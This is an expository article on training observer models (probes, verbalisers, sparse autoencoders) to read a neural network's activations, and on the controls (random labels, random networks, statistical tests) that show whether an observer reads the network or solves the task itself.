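# Training one neural network to explain another: whether the observer reads the network or solves the task itself

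## How a second model is trained to read a network, and where its answers can come from

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network between input and output. A common method is to train a second model on that network's internal activity. The second model may be a small classifier that outputs one label, such as "noun" or "positive review", or a language model that describes the activity in English. The network under study is the source network (papers also call it the target, subject or donor model), and the second model is the observer.

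The method is flexible, and researchers can apply it to networks they otherwise understand poorly. Its weakness is that the observer, as a trained model itself, can reach the right answer without using anything the source network computed.

### What the observer receives

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of numerical operations. Training sets the adjustable numbers in those operations, which are called weights. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Most current language models are transformers, which convert each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of processing stages called layers.

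In the standard account, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, each layer contains two modules. The attention module carries information from one token position to another, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector that came in. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

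$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the sum of the first two terms. This running total is the residual stream. An activation is the vector the network holds at one layer and one token position while it processes an input. In the Llama-2 family of language models it has between 4,096 and 8,192 entries, depending on the size of the model.

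Each layer adds to the stream, so a word's initial vector is still one term of the sum many layers later, unless some layer cancels it. Attention also adds information from earlier words. An activation therefore mixes what the network has computed with a good deal of information about the text itself.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further, usually on a smaller and more specific set of data. Many observers are fine-tuned copies of the source network. Researchers also fine-tune source networks to plant a known fact or habit in them, so they can check whether an observer finds it.

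### The recipe

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, set out the procedure formally for classifiers, and with small changes it covers most other observers:

1. Take a trained source network and freeze it, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run a set of inputs through it and record the activations at a chosen layer and token position.
3. Attach a target to each recording. This might be a label, a number, or the answer to a question about the input.
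4. Train the observer to produce the target from the activation.
5. Test the observer on inputs that played no part in its training.

If $h(x)$ is the activation that input $x$ produces, $y$ the target, $g$ the observer and $L$ a measure of error (the loss), then training looks for

$$\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L\big(g(h(x)),\,y\big)\big],$$

the observer with the smallest expected error. Only $g$ varies. With a language model as observer, $y$ is a piece of text, and the loss is high when the observer gives the words of that text a low probability. Natural language autoencoders need no labels, because a further network has to rebuild the activation from the observer's description and the error of that rebuilding serves as the loss.

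In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained an observer to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. They ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2 models and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name. The observer was a linear probe, which only multiplies the activation by a matrix of learned weights. With the largest model, it reached an R² of 0.91 on places outside the training set. An R² of 1 is perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

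The formula scores the observer only on how well it matches $y$. It has no term that favours the source network's own work over other ways of reaching the target, so a good score always results from $h$ and $g$ together.

Early work paid less attention to this. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached linear classifiers, which they called "probes", to every layer of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers measuring temperature at many places at once. Belinkov traces similar experiments back to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on fixed word vectors. By 2019 the thermometer comparison seemed to understate the probe's own contribution to the results. Hewitt (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, proposed thinking of probes instead as craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well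 as on the materials they receive.

### Four origins of one right answer

Suppose the source network processes the sentence "After a week in France she took the train to Lyon." An observer receives the activation at "Lyon" and must name the country the city is in. It outputs "France".

The source network may have computed the answer. In that case, its training on text left a link between Lyon and France in its weights, and the vector at "Lyon" acquired a component for the country in the middle layers. Researchers usually hope they are observing this case.

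But "France" also appears in the sentence, six words before "Lyon". Attention can carry it forward to the later position, where the observer reads it from the activation. The observer's answer then repeats part of the input, which anyone could have found by reading the sentence.

An observer that is a language model can also answer from its parametric knowledge, the facts held in its own weights. The activation may carry no more than the identity of the word "Lyon", and the observer supplies the country. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) drew attention to this possibility. In its full form, called text inversion, the observer recovers the input text from the activations and answers from that text, much as it would if the sentence were in its prompt.

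Finally, the answer may come from the observer's training. If Lyon appeared in the training examples with the label "France", the observer can memorize the pairing of that word's vector with that label. Or it may have learned only which labels are common. If a third of the training sentences concern France, "France" is a decent guess for any activation.

The observer outputs "France" in every case, so to tell the cases apart, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes too.

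| Origin of "France" | Change to make | Result that points to this origin |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the source network | Remove "France" from the sentence and fine-tune the source network until it places Lyon in Peru, leaving the observer alone | The observer now answers "Peru" |
| Input text | Remove "France" from the sentence | The right answer disappears |
| Observer's own knowledge | The same fine-tuning towards Peru, again without "France" in the sentence | The observer still answers "France" |
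| Pairing learned in observer training | Keep Lyon out of the observer's training set | The observer fails on Lyon but not on the cities it trained on |
| Guessing habit from observer training | Substitute an activation from an unrelated sentence | The observer answers "France" anyway |

An answer rarely has a single origin. Text inversion needs both the text in the activation and the observer's knowledge. An observer that keeps answering "France" after the fine-tuning may also have memorised the pairing from its labels, so that test has to be combined with another. A useful first step is to give the text alone to a model comparable to the observer. If that model does just as well, the observer's score is no evidence that it took anything from the source network beyond that network's input. Li and colleagues found this for several tests that earlier work had relied on.

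They also define a stricter standard, under which information is privileged when researchers can get it by inspecting the source network's internals but not by prompting the network. Even a link between Lyon and France that the source network computed would not count, because researchers can ask the network where Lyon is. An answer can therefore originate in the source network even if getting it doesn't require inspecting the network's internals.

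### The same problem on a world map

Gurnee and Tegmark raised this ambiguity about their own results. They wrote that the model might have one feature per country, which is on when a place lies in that country and off otherwise. A linear probe could then learn each country's average latitude and longitude from its training labels, add up the features with those weights, and put every city at the centre of the right country. The probe would score well even though the network represented only which country each place is in, and the coordinates came from the probe's labels.

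Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. They measured the proximity error, which for each place is the share of places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own predicted location is. For the largest Llama-2 model, the error more than doubled when the country was missing from the probe's training data, from 0.071 to 0.164, but stayed far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others, but not in the right spot. They called this weak evidence that the model represents space and that the probe memorises the conversion into human coordinates, but conceded that a hierarchy of features marking which country and larger region a place belongs to could produce the same pattern.

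Later work gives more reason for the cautious reading. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis without a language model. He represented each place by an average of fixed word vectors, which record only which words tend to occur near which others, and trained the same kind of linear probe on these averages. The probes reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on the same places. Llama-2 still scores clearly higher, but Barenholtz found that most of the difference comes from identifying the right country. Within countries, neither kind of vector ordered places well. The Llama-2 probes had scored lowest on New York City, with an R² of 0.22 for the smallest model. On boroughs missing from the training data, that model's proximity error was 0.473, close to random. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) concludes that such scores cannot distinguish a spatial model of the city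 from cues in the names themselves.

So the activations carry information about where places are, beyond what fixed word associations provide. The R² of 0.91 is not enough to show that the language model holds a map rather than a good sorting of places into countries.

### Present, easy to extract, used

Even when the information plainly comes from the activation, researchers draw conclusions of very different strength from it.

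The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that some observer, however complicated, could recover it. This is often true but not very interesting. Hewitt compares it to a camera. We can train a network to recognise objects in a camera's pictures, but nobody concludes that the camera has learned to recognise objects. In this sense, an activation that preserves the whole input sentence contains everything that could be worked out from the sentence.

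A stronger claim is that the information is in a form that a simple observer can extract. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference by comparing a photograph of a lion with a page of raw computer code. The code holds more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize a danger in time to react. Their measurements on ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, show that its layers rearrange information already present in the pixels into a form that a linear probe can use. A probe on the raw pixels named the wrong object for 99% of test images, compared with 31% for a probe on the output of the network's last block of layers.

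The strongest of the three claims is that the source network uses the information. Philosophers have made such use a condition for representation. Harding's 2023 criterion, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, requires that the system use the information to perform its task. A probe's accuracy cannot establish this, because the probe receives only the activation. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can contain information that is left over from earlier processing and that no later layer uses.

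Two results show that information can be present in a network, and easy to extract, without determining its output. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, had to give yes-or-no judgements of validity. It answered "yes" on all 1,200 trials and was right on exactly half of them, while a probe on its activations was right on 89.8%. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines only trials on which the model picked the wrong answer. In one setting, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the correct answer 74% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. The information may still have served some other purpose in the network, but these measurements cannot show whether it did.

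### Observers in use in 2026

Linear probes are still widely used, and they need the least compute when the question is fixed in advance. The newer observers are verbalisers, language models that report in words. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a growing family of them. Patchscopes and SelfIE are borderline cases because they use the source network itself, with no extra training. They insert an activation into that network as it processes a new prompt, and the network continues in words. LatentQA and activation oracles learn from examples to answer questions about activations. Natural language autoencoders learn to write descriptions from which another network can rebuild the activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports their use in safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release.

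More expressive observers do not necessarily recover more information. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether observers could detect that a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer. A linear probe detected this from the activation. The autoencoder's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and an activation oracle's answers helped little. If an observer doesn't mention something, that is therefore poor evidence that the activation lacks it.

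Observers also differ in how they can produce an answer without reading it from the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, warn that a verbaliser could make its own inferences and describe structure that the activation does not contain. They expect linear probes to have less capacity for this, and add that a direct question can prompt a plausible guess. A linear probe starts training with no knowledge of geography, so anything it contributes to the answer "France" must have been learned from its labels. A verbaliser usually starts as a copy of the source network, so its weights link Lyon to France for the same reason the source network's do. Agreement between the two is therefore very little evidence that the verbaliser read the answer from the activation.

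## Random labels and random networks as controls for probes

How much a probe can learn from its labels depends on its form and on the number of labelled examples.

### Linear and multilayer probes

For a task with a fixed set of labels, a linear probe computes one score per label from the activation $h$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b).$$

Each row of the matrix $A$ is a direction in activation space for one label, and that label scores highly when the activation points along its direction. The vector $b$ shifts the scores, and the softmax function converts them into positive numbers that sum to one. Such a probe can only use weighted sums of the activation's entries, so it cannot learn a rule like "noun if exactly one of these two features is present" unless the source network already has a feature for that combination.

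A multilayer probe, or MLP probe, is itself a small neural network. With one hidden layer, and leaving out the shift terms, it computes

$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\, g(W_1 h)\big),$$

where $g$ sets negative entries to zero. The hidden layer is the intermediate vector $g(W_1 h)$. The more entries it has, the more complicated the rules the probe can learn, and with enough of them it can approximate any continuous function of the activation.

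This flexibility causes a problem when the activation is a lossless encoding, meaning that no two inputs produce the same activation. Some function $h^{-1}$ then recovers the input from the activation, and for any task $f$ whatever,

$$f(x) = f\big(h^{-1}(h(x))\big).$$

The right label is therefore always a function of the activation, and a sufficiently expressive probe can learn that function from enough examples. This holds even if the source network learned nothing, as with the camera in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*.

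Real probes have limited size and limited data, so they can only partly learn the task themselves. Researchers estimate how much a probe learns on its own by removing the source network's knowledge from the experiment. They can train the probe on labels that no network could have learned from text, or run it on an untrained network.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used random labels as a control. They distinguish a word type, such as "dog" as an entry in the vocabulary, from its tokens, the individual occurrences of "dog" in a text. Their main task was part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, a corpus of newspaper text hand-labeled using a set of 45 tags. To build the control task, they drew one random tag for each word type and gave it to every token of that type. If the tag drawn for "dog" is "adverb",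 then every "dog" in the training and test text is labeled an adverb. They drew the tags in proportion to their real frequencies, so guessing a common tag works about equally well in both tasks.

No source network can have learned these labels, because they are random. But they are consistent, so a probe can learn them by recognising the word in its activation and storing the label that goes with it. If a share $s$ of the test tokens belongs to types that occur in the training text, and guessing succeeds at rate $c$, the best possible control accuracy is $s + (1-s)c$. The selectivity of a probe is then

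$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

In an invented example, a test set has 1,000 words and four equally common tags. The training text contains 880 of these words, and the other 120 are new. A linear probe and a multilayer probe each tag 950 words correctly, so their accuracy is the same. Researchers then retrain both probes on random tags. The multilayer probe stores the tags of all 880 familiar words and guesses a quarter of the new ones correctly, for a total of 880 + 30 = 910 correct. The linear probe stores the tags of only 400 words and guesses a quarter of the other 600 correctly, for a total of 400 + 150 = 550.

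| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 95% | 55% | 40 points |
| Multilayer | 95% | 91% | 4 points |

The linear probe could not have memorised enough separate word-tag pairs to reach 95% accuracy, so it must have relied on something that the activations of nouns, for example, have in common. The multilayer probe may have relied on the same thing, but it could also have reached most of its accuracy by memorising, and its accuracy on the real task doesn't show whether it did.

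Hewitt and Liang found almost this pattern in real probes. Their source network was ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read a text word by word and update a vector as they go. They also tested dependency edge prediction, in which the probe must find the word that each word grammatically depends on. In "the dog barked", "dog" depends on "barked". The control version randomly assigns each word type one of three rules, so that it always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. This task uses a bilinear probe instead of a linear one, and it scores a pair of words by $h_j^\top A h_i$.

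| Task | Probe | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

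On part of speech, adding a hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy by a tenth of a point but lowered selectivity by more than 20 points. On dependency edges, the probe with one hidden layer learned arbitrary rules slightly better than English grammar. The linear probe also memorised a great many words, since it got 71% of random tags right.

Memorising words also helps a probe on the real task. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) calculated that giving each word its most frequent tag in the training text is right 89.9% of the time on the same corpus. A probe that memorises words can therefore score about 90%, so the informative part of a 97% score is the roughly seven points above that.

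Several remedies raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy. For part of speech, an unusually small hidden layer worked best. With 10 entries instead of 1,000, the one-hidden-layer probe still had an accuracy of 97.2%, and its selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6. Training on fewer sentences also helped with part of speech, because the real task can be learned from fewer examples than the random one, but it reduced real accuracy too much on dependency edges. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked better for dependency edges. It raised the one-hidden-layer probe's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 and lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points.

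Dropout, which randomly sets entries to zero during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time. It did not reliably help the multilayer probes, and on part of speech it slightly lowered the selectivity of both. The bilinear probe's selectivity rose from 6.6 to 16.7. Researchers usually choose such methods to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. Memorising word-tag pairs does not widen that gap, because the same words recur in the test text and the stored tags are still right.

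These results do not mean that researchers should always use linear probes. Even after tuning for selectivity, the most accurate dependency probe had two hidden layers, and Hewitt and Liang think that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure.

### What random labels fail to detect

A control task measures how well a probe can recognise a word and store a label for it, but not whether the probe learned a general rule from its labels. Hewitt and Liang found a likely example of such a rule when they compared errors. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the multilayer probe often mislabelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe did so much less. They suspect that the multilayer probe had picked up separate cues for plurals and for names and combined them itself. Such a rule applies to words the probe has never encountered,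 but it does not help on a task with random labels.

The same gap remains when researchers rule out memorisation by other means. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how often a letter occurs in a word. They used no control task because no word appeared in both the training and the test set, so memorising words could not help the probe on the test set. This rules out memorisation, but a count is a sum, so a linear probe can compute it from an activation that only records which letter stands at each position. Neither the split by word nor a control task can show whether the probe or the source network counted the letters.

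Selectivity depends on the activation as well as the probe. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer tag parts of speech slightly better than probes on its second layer (97.2% against 96.6%). Earlier studies took this as a sign that the first layer represents parts of speech better, but selectivity is higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. The first layer is closer to the input, so word identity may be easier to find there, and the probe may use it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* acknowledges that the selectivity scores do not confirm this explanation and only reopen the question of which layer is better.

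Many recent studies call a weaker test a control task. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, and leave out the condition that a label must stay with its word type. If every example gets its own random label and the test examples are new, memorising the training labels doesn't help, and no probe can beat chance, however large it is. Hewitt and Liang drew this distinction, noting that their labels have a strong non-linguistic structure that labels drawn per example lack.

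*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels of a three-way classification task and retrained its probes on 13 language models. Average accuracy fell to chance (0.332), compared with 0.69 to 0.91 on the real labels. Shuffling is a useful check for faults in the evaluation, such as test examples leaking into the training set, but it does not limit what the probe could have learned from the real labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes its shuffled labels more modestly, as a check on the association between labels and activations.

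*Reasoning Theater* (2026) draws a conclusion that its random-label test does not support. The study used an attention probe, which learns how to weigh and combine the activations at many token positions, to predict the final answer of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 before the model gives it. The probe was right 87.98% of the time, compared with 31.85% for a linear probe. The attention probe might have done so much better because it solved some of the questions itself. The study retrained it on random labels, found that it then predicted the answers no better than chance, and concluded that the probe reads out information and performs no separate computation. But a probe that could solve every question on its own would also fail after training on random labels, so this result is not evidence that the attention probe reads the answer, though it may well do so.

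Other studies adapt the original control to their own problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a model recovers on a question when researchers patch in an activation from its written reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by identifying only the position. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate the same. All 50 probes in the main analysis had positive selectivity against this second control, so they did distinguish between activations at the same position. Mean selectivity was 0.284 and 0.263 for the two models tested, measured in AUROC (the chance that the probe ranks a success above a failure).

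*Excess Separability* (2026) argues that random labels should be paired with a second control when a probe tests for a property that distinguishes one set of texts from another. The study looks for signs that a model saw benchmark questions during training. Old and new questions may also differ in wording, so it compares the probe with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the sets. This covers part of what random labels miss, because a surface classifier can learn general rules as well as memorize examples.

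### Probing an untrained network

The other control keeps the labels and replaces the source network with one whose weights are random. Zhang and Bowman used this control systematically before control tasks existed. They compared LSTMs trained on several tasks, including translation and language modelling, with untrained ones. Their probes had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The probes predicted parts of speech and supertags, a much finer set of over 1,300 tags that record how a word combines with its neighbours. The table gives accuracies for the first LSTM layer.

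| Task and probe training data | Most frequent tag per word (%) | Untrained network (%) | Trained language model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, all data | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| Part of speech, 1% of data | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags, all data | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| Supertags, 1% of data | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

With all the data, training the network on 63 million sentences added only 3 points on part-of-speech tagging. The untrained network also beat the most-frequent-tag baseline, so the probe must have used each word's context as well as the word itself.

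A network with random weights still preserves information about its input. Each word has its own fixed input vector, and the random layers map equal inputs to equal outputs and similar inputs to fairly similar ones. An LSTM also carries traces of earlier words forward, whatever its weights. Zhang and Bowman suspected that their probes used these traces to recognise configurations of neighbouring words and memorised the tags that went with them. To test this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a single activation. The probes did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one. Training had evidently made the exact words harder to recover and the grammar easier, which is why probes on the trained networks kept most of their accuracy when they had little data to memorise from.

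Current models also score above chance when their weights are random. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for readable features in the raw entries of activations, both in trained models and in versions with random weights. The trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84 and the random versions 0.60 to 0.68, where chance is 0.5. The study attributes the random versions' above-chance scores to similarities between input vectors that the random layers preserve.

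The gap in probe accuracy between the trained and the random network measures how much the network's training made a property easier for a particular probe to extract with a particular amount of data. The gap can therefore change even when the networks stay the same. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, the gap for part-of-speech tagging grew from 3 points to 20 when they cut the probe's training data.

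The gap can also mislead in the other direction. Hewitt and Liang included an untrained LSTM, run on top of ELMo's own word vectors, in their experiments. A multilayer probe tagged parts of speech with 97.1% accuracy on this network and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer. Taken alone, these figures suggest that the second layer learned nothing about parts of speech. But selectivity was 1.6 on the untrained network and 8.8 on ELMo, and with linear probes it was 20.6 and 31.4. Word identity was harder to get from ELMo, so a probe on ELMo had to reach the same accuracy in a different way, presumably with information about grammar. An untrained network is an unusually good source for a probe that memorises, and an equal score does not mean that the two probes relied on the same information. Researchers therefore learn more from both controls than from either one. (Measures from information theory,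 which count how many bits a probe needs to describe the labels, address the same weakness of plain accuracy.)

### The dead salmon argument

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotional content. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so a few passed by chance.

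*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has the same problem in a more persistent form. It uses "dead salmon" for any case in which researchers run a full analysis on a system known to contain no relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. Its example is BERT, a 2018 language model, with all its weights randomised. On 300 sentences from film reviews, several components of the activations correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe scored above chance.

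Similar findings come from much of the field. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drove the output, can look just as plausible after researchers randomise the network's weights. Searches for circuits, the small subnetworks that supposedly carry out a task, have turned up incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even in random networks. Correcting for multiple tests would remove the chance correlations in the BERT example, but it does not help with results that are far above chance and still no better than those from a random network.

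The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions $q$ about the network they want answered, which explanations they would admit, and how they measure the discrepancy $D$ between the network's true answer and the explanation's. The quality of an explanation $e$ is then its expected error,

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big].$$

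Probe accuracy is a special case in which the allowed explanations are linear maps and $D$ counts wrong labels. A trained probe is estimated from a limited sample, so researchers should report it with a margin of error. They should also compare it with what they would find if a rival hypothesis about the network were true.

A fully random network represents the simplest rival hypothesis, that training contributed nothing. To test it, researchers repeat the whole analysis on $B$ randomised copies of the network and count how many score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is

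$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random copies scoring at least as well}\}}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper ran this test with 100 copies on three probing tasks.

Probes for the sentiment of film reviews clearly beat guessing on every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack part-of-speech information, since much of it is available in the input vectors and survives a pass through random layers. The sentiment result calls for the same caution, because it comes from 1,000 sentences and the advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers.

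The third task was predicting coordinates from place names, as in Gurnee and Tegmark's study, but with a much smaller language model, Pythia-160M. The paper kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, while trained layers raised it slightly. The final trained layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, so training them clearly made a difference. But most of what the probe found was already in the word vectors, in line with what Barenholtz found using fixed word vectors. A very small p-value can accompany a modest effect, so a study that reports only one of them gives a distorted picture.

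The paper calls beating a random network "a low bar". It also raises a deeper concern that several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well, so passing the test does not identify the right one. It responds to the objection that these flaws belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. Many of the fixes so far, including smaller probes and random baselines, are statistical ones that researchers introduced case by case, and the paper argues that the field should apply them routinely. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

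### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The most discussed "dead salmon", a plausible-looking finding from a network that has learned nothing, involves sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are observers that learn without labels. An SAE turns an activation into a long list of numbers called latents, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation by adding up learned directions weighted by those numbers. Researchers hope that each latent stands for a recognisable concept, such as legal terminology. There are far too many latents to inspect by hand, so in automated interpretability a language model writes an explanation of each one from the texts that activate it most. A language model then uses that explanation to predict where else the latent is active, and the latent is scored by how well the predictions match its actual activity.

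Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several random versions. One was the model before its first training step. Others had new random weights of the same average size as the trained ones, with or without the original word vectors. Another fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each word, so a word had no stable representation.

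The noise version scored near chance, as expected. The random networks scored much closer to the trained ones than the noise version did. In the largest model their curves overlapped, while in the smallest models the trained version scored visibly higher. The usual measures of how well an SAE rebuilds activations showed broadly the same pattern. A high average score therefore does not prove that the SAE found anything the network learned.

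Heap and colleagues then looked at how many different tokens activate a latent. In the trained networks, this range grew from layer to layer. In the random networks it stayed narrow, and latents tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. A latent that fires only on the word "file" is trivial to explain and predict, so it scores well whether or not the network has learned anything.

Researchers who replied in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* gave much the same explanation but drew a milder conclusion. One blamed the evaluation method and was willing to bet that features from random networks are much worse. Another pointed out that Anthropic had already tried an SAE on a random one-layer model in 2023 and found many single-token features and others that made no sense. These replies contradict Heap and colleagues less than they seem to, because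 Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs capture nothing beyond what a random network offers. Both sides accept that the scores do not reflect a real difference, so anyone who cites such a score as evidence of learned concepts still has to report the score for a random network.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, moved the randomness from the source network to the observer. They trained SAEs on ordinary language models but fixed parts of the SAE at random values, or kept its directions close to their random starting points. These constrained SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's facts. The second constraint was fairly loose, however, because it only required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction. That allows a learned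 component 60% as long as the direction itself, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, an SAE can learn a good deal within that margin.

Their experiment on artificial data is harder to dismiss because the true features were known. They built activations from 3,200 features, some common and some rare, and trained four kinds of SAE to find them. All four reproduced 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

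### Choosing the comparison

Probe studies now often combine controls, because no single one suits every task. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) probed seven language models in six languages and used a different control for each of three tasks. For parts of speech, they built a control task like Hewitt and Liang's. For recognising names of people and places, they used randomly re-initialised copies of the models, because a name can span several words and it is unclear how to give such a span a fixed random label. For classifying news articles by topic, they compared the models with an untrained LSTM, because a topic belongs to the whole text rather than to individual words.

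Selectivity was positive at every layer for all the languages except Igbo, and for names the trained models beat their random copies throughout. On news topics in Luganda, some layers of the trained models had accuracies that would have looked modestly successful without a baseline but were lower than the untrained LSTM's. Aduah and Meyer could not explain this result.

A random network is often too weak a control, and a network trained on something else can be a better one. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks that solve equations from physics. It compared each with untrained networks and networks trained on different equations, and counted a result only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of this combined group. The study rejected shuffled labels as a baseline because every physical quantity it looked for passed that test easily. These quantities vary smoothly across space, as do the outputs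 of almost any network, and shuffling the labels destroys that smoothness.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) shows how much the choice of control can matter. Its probe predicted which prompts would trigger an unusual kind of response in a language model with 70 billion parameters. In the later layers, the probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.83 to 0.87, where guessing gives 0.5, and it beat all 200 runs with shuffled labels. The researchers then trained the same probe on a model with one billion parameters that had never produced these responses, and it reached 0.72. The small model's activations could not contain information about a tendency to respond this way, so the probe must have been detecting a property of the prompts, which the researchers identify as their ambiguity. The probe therefore achieved more than half of its improvement over guessing on a model without the behaviour.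 The remaining 14 points are better evidence about the large model, but the researchers note that some of them may only reflect its more detailed representation of the same prompts.

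## What it means for activations to contain extractable information

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to find out whether a probe reads a property from the activations or learns the task itself. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that there is no difference between the two in information-theoretic terms. If they are right, a probing result can't be criticised on the grounds that the probe learned the task. The dispute is about what it means for an activation to contain information, and it led to several measures of how easily an observer can extract that information.

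### Probing as a measurement of mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a label $Y$ it is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y),$$

which comes to 2 bits for four equally common tags. Writing $R$ for the activation, $H(Y \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. The difference is the mutual information,

$$I(Y;R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R),$$

and Pimentel and colleagues propose that probing is an attempt to estimate it.

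The true probabilities $p$ of the labels are unknown, so researchers train a probe that outputs estimates $q$. The average loss of the probe on new data, in bits, is

$$H_q(Y \mid R) = H(Y \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The last term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is the number of extra bits needed because $q$ differs from $p$. It is never negative, so $H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid R)$ never exceeds the mutual information, and a better probe comes closer to the true value. On this view, researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex, because restricting themselves to a linear probe only makes the estimate worse.

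The second step of the argument uses the data-processing inequality, which says that no computation on data can add information about something else. An activation $R$ is a function of the input text $X$, so $I(Y;R) \le I(Y;X)$ for a label $Y$. If the activation encodes the text losslessly, the inequality also holds in the other direction, and the activation contains exactly as much information about the label as the text does. Pimentel and colleagues consider this condition mild, because a network would have to map two different sentences to the same vector to violate it. Researchers therefore know that the two amounts of information are equal before they train a probe, and Pimentel and colleagues suggest that probing "may not be a well grounded enterprise at all".

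The paper nevertheless offers a baseline of its own. A control task replaces the labels, whereas a control function $c$ keeps the labels and removes something from the activation. Pimentel and colleagues replaced each activation with a fixed vector for the word, which discards the context. The information gain is

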